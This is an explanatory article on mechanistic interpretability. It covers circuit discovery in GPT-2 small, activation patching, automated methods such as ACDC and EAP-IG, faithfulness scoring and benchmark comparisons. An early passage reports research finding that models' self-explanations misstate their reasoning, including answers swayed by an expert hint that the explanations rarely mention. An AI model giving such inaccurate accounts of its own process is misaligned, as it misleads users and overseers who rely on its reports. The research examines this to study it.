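# Mechanistic interpretability of large language models, and why dependence on prompt details makes it harder

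## What does mechanistic interpretability try to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs in terms of the computations inside it. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write its inner workings by hand. Training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that then stay fixed and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of its parameters, but reading them is not enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

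The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has become a standard test case. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on over 100,000 sentences of the same kind, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The answer to why the model picks "Mary" depends on what kind of explanation one wants.

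### Words, self-reports and computations

One sort of answer names the words in the prompt that mattered. Input attribution methods, also called saliency methods, give every input word a score for its influence on the output. The simplest of them deletes a word and measures how far the output moves. Since many words could follow "gave a drink to", Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, made the question sharper: why "Mary" and not "John"? The deletion score for a word *s* in the prompt *x* then becomes

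(m_Mary(*x*) − m_Mary(*x* without *s*)) − (m_John(*x*) − m_John(*x* without *s*)),

where m is the model's output for each name. A large positive score means that *s* was helping "Mary" against "John". Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly.

These methods can give conflicting results. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compared several on GPT-2 small and similar models. In a sentence where the model had to choose between "has" and "have", two gradient methods and the deletion method disagreed about which words mattered, and none of the three identified the noun that determines the verb form. Their own newer method did better. For the name prompts, though, they counted only the earlier "Mary" as correct evidence, which seems too narrow,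 because a reader needs the second "John" to know who is giving the drink. Even perfect scores would not show what the model does with the words.

One can also ask the model how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, after it had correctly added 36 and 59. The model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the computation they traced inside it looked different. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, while a parallel path determined that it ended in 5. Their explanation is that the model learns to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

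Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured a similar gap on small open models. The experiment added one sentence to multiple-choice questions, reporting that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Explanations requested afterwards credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the four models in the study, and in 6.4% for the fourth. A model generates such an explanation in a further run, with the answer already in the text, and that run may not draw on whatever produced the answer. However, the later run might use the expert's opinion internally without mentioning it, and a transcript can't distinguish that case from one where the run doesn't use the opinion at all.

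Some of models' self-reports are accurate. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) collects evidence that models can sometimes state rules they learned only implicitly in training, and that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does better than other models trained to predict it. Critics reply that similarity between models explains much of this advantage in at least some tests. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the usual distinction between an explanation that accurately reflects the decision process and one that merely sounds reasonable. Telling the two apart requires independent knowledge of the process.

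Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the process inside a model that produces its output. For the Mary prompt, Wang and colleagues' explanation is roughly that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. They also say which parts of the model do this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires such an explanation to concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, describe the causal process from end to end, and be open to refutation.

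### From image models to transformers

Around 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to the classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish a different approach from saliency methods, which were attracting growing doubt.

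That programme began with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in it that respond to curves at a particular angle, others that respond to dog heads, and one that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. They argued that researchers could read such combinations from the connection weights as small algorithms. For the curve detectors, they gave seven lines of evidence, including a reconstruction with every weight set by hand that behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that this rigour limits scope, since a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the whole model's behaviour.

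Mechanistic interpretability is based on a comparison with reverse engineering software, which Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) works out part by part. The parameters correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, to the contents of memory. Nobody can check a model's behaviour on every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A saliency map avoids this problem by describing only the neighbourhood of one input. A programmer who reverse engineers a program can instead study its code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A model's parameters are finite too. If people could read them as code, they would have an explanation that does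 not grow with the number of cases.

In 2021, after several of the researchers had gone to Anthropic, the work moved to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with toy models of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, which they had found much harder to understand. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had 96 layers. They said they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse engineering models of that kind.

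Researchers in natural language processing had already been looking inside language models since at least 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newcomers often reinvented their methods. They count four current uses of the label "mechanistic interpretability", ranging from research that establishes causal mechanisms to any interpretability research at all. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) still find little unity in the field and complain that studies often do not define the basic causal units.

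### The Mary prompt inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture that nearly all large language models share. It receives the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. This prompt has fourteen tokens, made up of thirteen words and a comma. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers that represents the token and adds a second list that represents its position in the text. The result is the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

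The streams pass through 12 layers, and each layer has two parts. The first contains 12 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Take a head at work on the last token, "to". It gives every position so far a weight by comparing numbers computed at "to" (the query) with numbers computed at each position (the keys). The weights add up to one. The head then averages information from those positions accordingly and adds the result to the stream at "to". In symbols, with *x_j* for the stream at position *j* and *A_ij* for the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the head adds

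W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

to the stream at position *i*. The weights *A* determine where the information comes from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine which information the head copies and in what form it arrives. Attention heads are the only route by which "Mary" can influence the last position, because everything else in the model works on one position at a time.

The second part of each layer consists of multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one stream and passes it through a non-linear function. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds the scaled list to the same stream.

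After the last layer the model turns the stream at "to" into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. As Ferrando and colleagues write it out, each logit is itself a sum:

logit(Mary) = u·x₀ + Σ u·a_l + Σ u·m_l.

Here *u* is the list of numbers that represents "Mary" in the output matrix, *x₀* is the stream's starting value, and *a_l* and *m_l* are what the attention heads and the MLP neurons of layer *l* added. In practice, a rescaling step before the output complicates this slightly. A final function turns the logits into probabilities, and only the differences between logits affect the result. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words could follow.

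The sum shows which components raised the logit of "Mary" at the last step, but not where their information came from, because by the later layers each stream mixes information from several positions. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with "Once upon a time". Suppose two streams add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and "upon" makes up half of the first stream and a quarter of the second. Then "upon" is credited with 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

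### Features, circuits and mechanisms

At the second "John", it would help the model to represent that the name has occurred before. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the text that the model represents internally, and they often look for features as directions in the space of activations. Single neurons would be easier to work with, but many respond to several unrelated things (one in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars), apparently because networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons. Olah concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. A definition limited to what people can put into words excludes whatever they don't understand, but one that allows any function of the input includes arbitrary mixtures such as "car or cat".

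To find out whether a component matters for "Mary", researchers ablate it, meaning they remove its contribution and watch the output. The crudest way is to set the contribution to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value. They instead replaced the contribution with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head carries but preserves the information that it carries a name. They computed a separate average for each sentence pattern, since the same position can hold a verb in one pattern and a subject in another, so even this basic tool depended on wording. Its results also depend on which other components remain. The model still did well when they removed any one MLP layer other than the first, but failed when they removed all the MLP layers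 after the first at once.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that largely reproduces the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. Researchers run the circuit on its own by ablating the rest of the model. The parts of a circuit were features in the work on images and attention heads in the work by Wang and colleagues.

The mechanism is the computation itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a causal mechanism as a lawlike function from some variables, the causes, to others, the effects. "Discard the repeated name" is a candidate mechanism for the Mary prompt. A list of heads is a circuit, and two different lists could in principle carry out the same mechanism. The word "causal" matters because a model can contain information it does not use. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, the expert's chosen option could be read from the activations very accurately, and editing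 the activations along the corresponding direction had a clear effect on the explanation run. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

### One prompt, a template, a task, a whole model

The narrowest explanation covers one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues' account of how a model adds 36 + 59 starts from a diagram of the model's computation on that prompt. In the diagram, the attention weights are fixed at the values they had on that prompt, so strictly speaking it describes only that prompt. They report that such diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

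A wider explanation covers a template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for the names, the place and the object. Extending an explanation from one prompt to the template assumes that the model treats every way of filling the slots alike. Ignoring small differences in the pattern assumes that those are harmless too. In GPT-2 small, removing the comma after "store" deletes one of the fourteen residual streams and changes the position of every later token, so the numbers at the second "John" and at "to" change as well. The same heads may still do the same work. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output. If the model then answers something other than "Mary", the explanation of why it answered "Mary" cannot fully explain the new answer.

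Mechanistic interpretability can also try to explain the whole task, which here means picking the right recipient in any sentence that calls for one. Wang and colleagues worked with 15 templates and also tested prompts just outside them, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. The right answer is still "Mary", but the share of prompts on which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

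Their explanation predicted this kind of failure, which supports it. It does less well at explaining why the model still preferred "Mary" on the remaining three quarters of the prompts, because both names are repeated and a procedure that discards repeated names would have none left to output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand these cases. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) extends the test to prompts in which "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice, so a procedure that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John".

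At its broadest, mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the whole model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. This requires the same circuits to apply across different wordings of a prompt. If every change of wording involved different components, the list of circuits would grow with the list of prompts, and reverse engineering would lose the advantage that made it attractive.

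Some components work across different prompts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model had to work out a year from a volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model was using the same addition step for citations. They suspect that the mechanisms they found operate beyond the examples they studied, but cannot guarantee it.

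## How do researchers find the circuit behind a prediction?

Wang and colleagues explain the Mary prompt with 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They could not have found this explanation through ablation alone, which can show that the model does worse without a head, but not what information the head carries or which later components use it. To find that out, researchers compare the model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect.

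### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses the original Mary prompt, and the researcher stores every activation. The corrupted run uses a prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as one with the second "John" changed to "Bob". No name then occurs twice, so the prompt gives little basis for predicting "Mary" over "John". The patched run uses one of these two prompts, but the researcher replaces the activation of a chosen component with its value from the other run. The model then recomputes everything downstream as usual, and the researcher measures the new logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

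Researchers can overwrite activations in either direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide to the method, calls these directions noising and denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts a corrupted value. If the logit difference falls, the behaviour depended on what that activation carried. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean value. If the logit difference recovers, that one activation was enough to restore the behaviour.

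Noising and denoising can give conflicting results. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two separate circuits for the same task, each sufficient on its own. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so a researcher who ran only this test would conclude that neither matters. Denoising one, however, restores the behaviour completely. If the model instead needed both circuits, noising either would break the behaviour, and denoising only one would restore none of it.

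The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. A corrupted prompt with "Bob gave a drink to" repeats no name, while one with "Mary gave a drink to" repeats a different name from the original. A head that only signals that some name has occurred before would show up with the first prompt but probably not with the second. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, say that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

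Patching position by position also requires the tokens of the two prompts to line up. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long so that their sentences would align. Comparing the Mary prompt with a version without the comma is harder, because researchers have to decide which positions correspond.

When a patched head changes the output, its effect may have gone straight to the logits or through later heads that read what it wrote. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. Suppose one wants the direct effect of a head *h* on a receiver *R*, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. This takes four runs:

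1. Run the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with *h* set to its corrupted value and every other attention head frozen at its clean value, while the MLP layers recompute. Record what *R* would now receive.
4. Run the clean prompt again with *R* set to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

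The other heads cannot react in the third run, so no effect reaches *R* through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### The circuit for the Mary prompt

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits, and the logit difference fell sharply for three heads: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). At the last token, "to", these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's output matrices and looked at the resulting logits. The name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

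Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". What a head attends to depends on its query, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John". When the researchers corrupted the input from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named the four heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

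An S-inhibition head could be passing on which word to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the outputs of these heads on altered prompts and patched them into the original run. Outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" carry the right word but the wrong position. They moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Outputs from prompts with random names in the original positions only lowered it to 2.45. Over the six combinations they tried, a simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original value:

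logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*.

Here *p* is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and *t* is 1 for the right name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position is the stronger signal. It also seems to be relative, since outputs from prompts with longer openings worked just as well if the distance between the two mentions of "John" stayed the same.

The position signal comes from heads that act at the second "John". Some of them, the duplicate-token heads, attend directly to the first "John". Others, the induction heads, attend to the word "went", because previous-token heads have already recorded there that the preceding word was "John". Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in toy models as a way of continuing repeated text. In this circuit they apparently only help locate the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work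 out how.

| Class of head | Heads | Role on the Mary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find "went" and hence the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
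| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate, for the most part, when the name movers are missing |

The two negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so limit its training loss when it is wrong.

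When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour. Some that had barely contributed, the backup heads, now did most of the copying, and one of the negative heads even began to help. Wang and colleagues suggest that this comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours networks that still work without them, but they did not test the idea. They chose the eight backup heads by an arbitrary cut-off, an effect above 2%, and only four of them closely resemble ordinary name movers. Anyone who had relied on ablation alone would have concluded that the three most important heads at the output hardly matter.

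### How much of the behaviour does a circuit reproduce?

When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside their circuit, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left all the MLP layers in place, so this figure measures how well the circuit's 26 heads perform together with MLP layers that the explanation does not cover.

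Later work usually measures performance from a corrupted baseline. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define the faithfulness of a circuit as

faithfulness = (*c* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*),

where *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompts, *b′* is its score on the corrupted ones, and *c* is the circuit's score. To get *c*, they run the clean prompts but give every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value.

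Take a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink. The model should then favour "John" about as strongly as it favoured "Mary" before, which makes the logit difference about 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. Suppose that a circuit scores 2.84 (an invented value). Its faithfulness is

(2.84 − (−3.55)) / (3.55 − (−3.55)) = 6.39 / 7.10 = 0.90.

With "Bob" in the corrupted prompt, the baseline would be near zero, and a circuit that scored the same 2.84 would have a faithfulness of only 0.80. Faithfulness figures are therefore hard to compare unless they are based on the same kind of corrupted prompt. Faithfulness can also go above 1 if the circuit scores higher than the full model, or below 0 if it scores lower than the corrupted baseline. A circuit without the negative name movers could easily have a faithfulness above 1.

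A circuit can be highly faithful without being complete. In the imagined model with two redundant circuits, either one alone would be perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only one leaves out half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the two again. The two stayed close when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as theirs but failed the completeness tests more easily.

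### ACDC: testing one connection at a time

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, with many rounds of patching and inspection. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A researcher still has to pick the behaviour, the prompts and the level of detail, and interpret the resulting circuit.

Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one node's contribution to the input of one later node without changing it for the others. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small.

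ACDC starts with the whole graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it removes one incoming edge by giving it its corrupted value, and then compares the predictions of what remains with those of the full model. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. With *G* for the full model and *H* for the graph so far, ACDC deletes edge *e* for good if

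D(*G* ‖ *H* without *e*) − D(*G* ‖ *H*) < τ.

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit. Testing each edge requires a new run of the model over all the prompts, so GPT-2 small needs tens of thousands of runs. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes more compute.

One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. All 68 edges that ACDC kept were among those that earlier researchers had found by hand. On the name task, ACDC recovered heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit but tended to miss the negative name movers. It found them only at very small thresholds with the KL divergence, and not at all when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead. A search that keeps whatever helps the right answer will discard heads that work against it. The results also varied a good deal with the threshold and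 the metric, and in one case with the order in which ACDC visited the edges.

### Estimating every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of experiments with an estimate. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the gradient of the logit difference (or of any other measured quantity *L*) with respect to an activation. If this rate of change stayed constant, one could multiply it by the full distance between the clean and the corrupted activation and get the effect of patching. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the score is

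EAP(*u*→*v*) = (*z′_u* − *z_u*) · ∇_v L(clean prompt),

where *z_u* and *z′_u* are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to the input of *v*. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradients for all the nodes. EAP thus needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. The researcher then sorts the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

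The estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the true effects of patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because it only has to rank the important edges near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then running ACDC on what is left.

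A more serious problem arises where the gradient is zero. Suppose that an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the logit difference rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching would lower the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 and drops it.

Hanna and colleagues' solution, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients from research on input attribution. It measures the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and takes the average:

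EAP-IG(*u*→*v*) = (*z′_u* − *z_u*) · (1/K) Σ_{k=1}^{K} ∇_v L(*x′* + (k/K)(*x* − *x′*)).

Here *x* and *x′* are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of the clean and corrupted prompts at the model's input. The points in between are blends, such as four fifths "John" and one fifth "Bob", that don't correspond to any actual text. In the invented example, if the activation moves evenly with the blend, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the score is (0 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.8, close to the true value of −1. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP but still far less time than testing every edge.

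They compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. In sentences like "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to choose a plural verb, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which nearly everything else depends on, but EAP-IG found it. On the task of naming a capital city's country, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size. On the name task, exact patching quickly gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6 when they used the logit difference.

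### The average over prompts

All these methods combine many prompts into one result. ACDC averages the KL divergence over the dataset before it decides on an edge. EAP and EAP-IG calculate a score for each edge *e* on each prompt *x_i* and then take

score(*e*) = (1/n) Σ_i score(*e*; *x_i*).

The researcher selects edges by this average and gets a single circuit. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, this assumes that the model performs the same computation on every prompt, and no later step checks that assumption. An edge that scores 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half averages zero and drops out of the circuit, although it matters on every prompt. An edge that matters for only one kind of wording gets an average closer to zero, so whether it enters the circuit depends on how many prompts in the dataset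 have that wording.

To see what averaging does with two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks: addition, and saying what a box contains after reading sentences such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet EAP-IG, run on an equal mixture of the tasks, returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. These scores match or exceed those of the separate circuits, so a researcher could not have told from them that the circuit contained two mechanisms. Most of its edges came from one task's circuit or the other's, and 28% were in both.

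The same mixture could occur with two phrasings of the Mary prompt, where it would be much harder to notice than with sums and boxes, which are obviously different tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), which replaces integrated gradients with a related score called conductance, reports that different templates for one task do activate different circuits.

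### Comparing circuits by their edges

If researchers extract one circuit for each wording, they need a way to compare them. The usual measure is edge overlap, also called the Jaccard index: the number of edges that both circuits contain, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Here are three invented circuits with four edges each:

- Circuit A: 0.1→7.9, 5.5→7.9, 7.9→9.9, 9.9→output
- Circuit B: 0.1→7.9, 3.0→7.9, 7.9→9.9, 9.9→output
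- Circuit C: 0.1→7.9, 5.5→7.9, 7.9→9.9, 3.0→8.6

A and B share three of the five edges that appear in either circuit, so their overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The overlap of A and C is also 0.6. But B differs from A only in which head locates the repeated name, whereas C has no connection to the output, so it can't affect the prediction.

Hanna and colleagues found the same problem in real circuits. When they ran the circuit for one task on another task's prompts, circuits with very low overlap generally failed. In the middle range, overlap predicted little about how well a circuit would do on the other task. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country shared 58% of their nodes by the same measure. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the categories. Overlap is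 the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

### Which methods lead?

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same models and prompts. Its circuit tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The final test on the name task uses names that are not in the public data.

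The benchmark requires each method to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. It plots faithfulness against size and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even when they outdo the model. On the name task in Gemma-2, for example, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did, averaged over all sizes. CMD penalises such overshooting, so it is the better guide to whether a circuit explains the model.

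These are some of the CMD scores that Mueller and colleagues report. They cover both the version of EAP-IG described above, which blends the inputs, and a slower version that blends activations layer by layer.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Harder science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
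| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both scores. Its lead over plain EAP is wide on CPR but narrow on CMD, where EAP-IG averages about 0.07 and EAP about 0.08 over eleven combinations of model and task. Exact patching did badly on Qwen, perhaps because it takes so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, which is weak evidence of what happens when thousands are removed at once. Circuits made of whole nodes did worse than circuits made of edges.

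The low numbers make all of these methods look somewhat better than they are. The area gives equal weight to every circuit size, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of the range, even though those are the ones a person could hope to understand.

Later entries improved on some of these scores, but no method leads on all of them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The best CPR scores came from an entry that averages the edge scores of four methods, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). It reached 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG, but has results for only three of the eleven combinations. Another team did well on CMD by resampling the prompts and discarding edges whose scores kept changing sign. This helps somewhat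 when prompts give conflicting scores, but it also removes the evidence of the conflict. The same method scored 0.45 on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

EAP-IG remains the usual starting point, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. The newest comparison, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), tests JunTaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components, which matter when backup heads can take over for missing ones. Over twelve combinations of model and task, JunTaLearner's CMD averaged about 0.24, against 0.92 for a rival method, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. These scores are for circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers, so they are not directly comparable with the edge scores in the table.

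## Should a model be explained in neurons or in learned features?

The circuits described so far consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, and a circuit that lists "MLP 5" as a single node doesn't show which of them mattered or what they did. To explain an MLP layer, researchers need smaller units. Neurons are the obvious candidates because finding them requires no training. But since about 2023 most researchers have preferred features, which a second network has to learn from the activations. In October and November 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued for going back to neurons.

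### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cats and cars. If polysemantic neurons are common, a circuit made of neurons is hard to interpret, because the same neuron could indicate a cat on one input and a car on another.

Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2022 that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) splits into two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that features correspond to directions in activation space, which need not line up with single neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Features then interfere when several are active at once, but if each is active only rarely, the gain in capacity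 outweighs the occasional errors.

The smallest case is three features in two dimensions, for which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses colours. Suppose that two neurons represent them like this (the numbers are invented):

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

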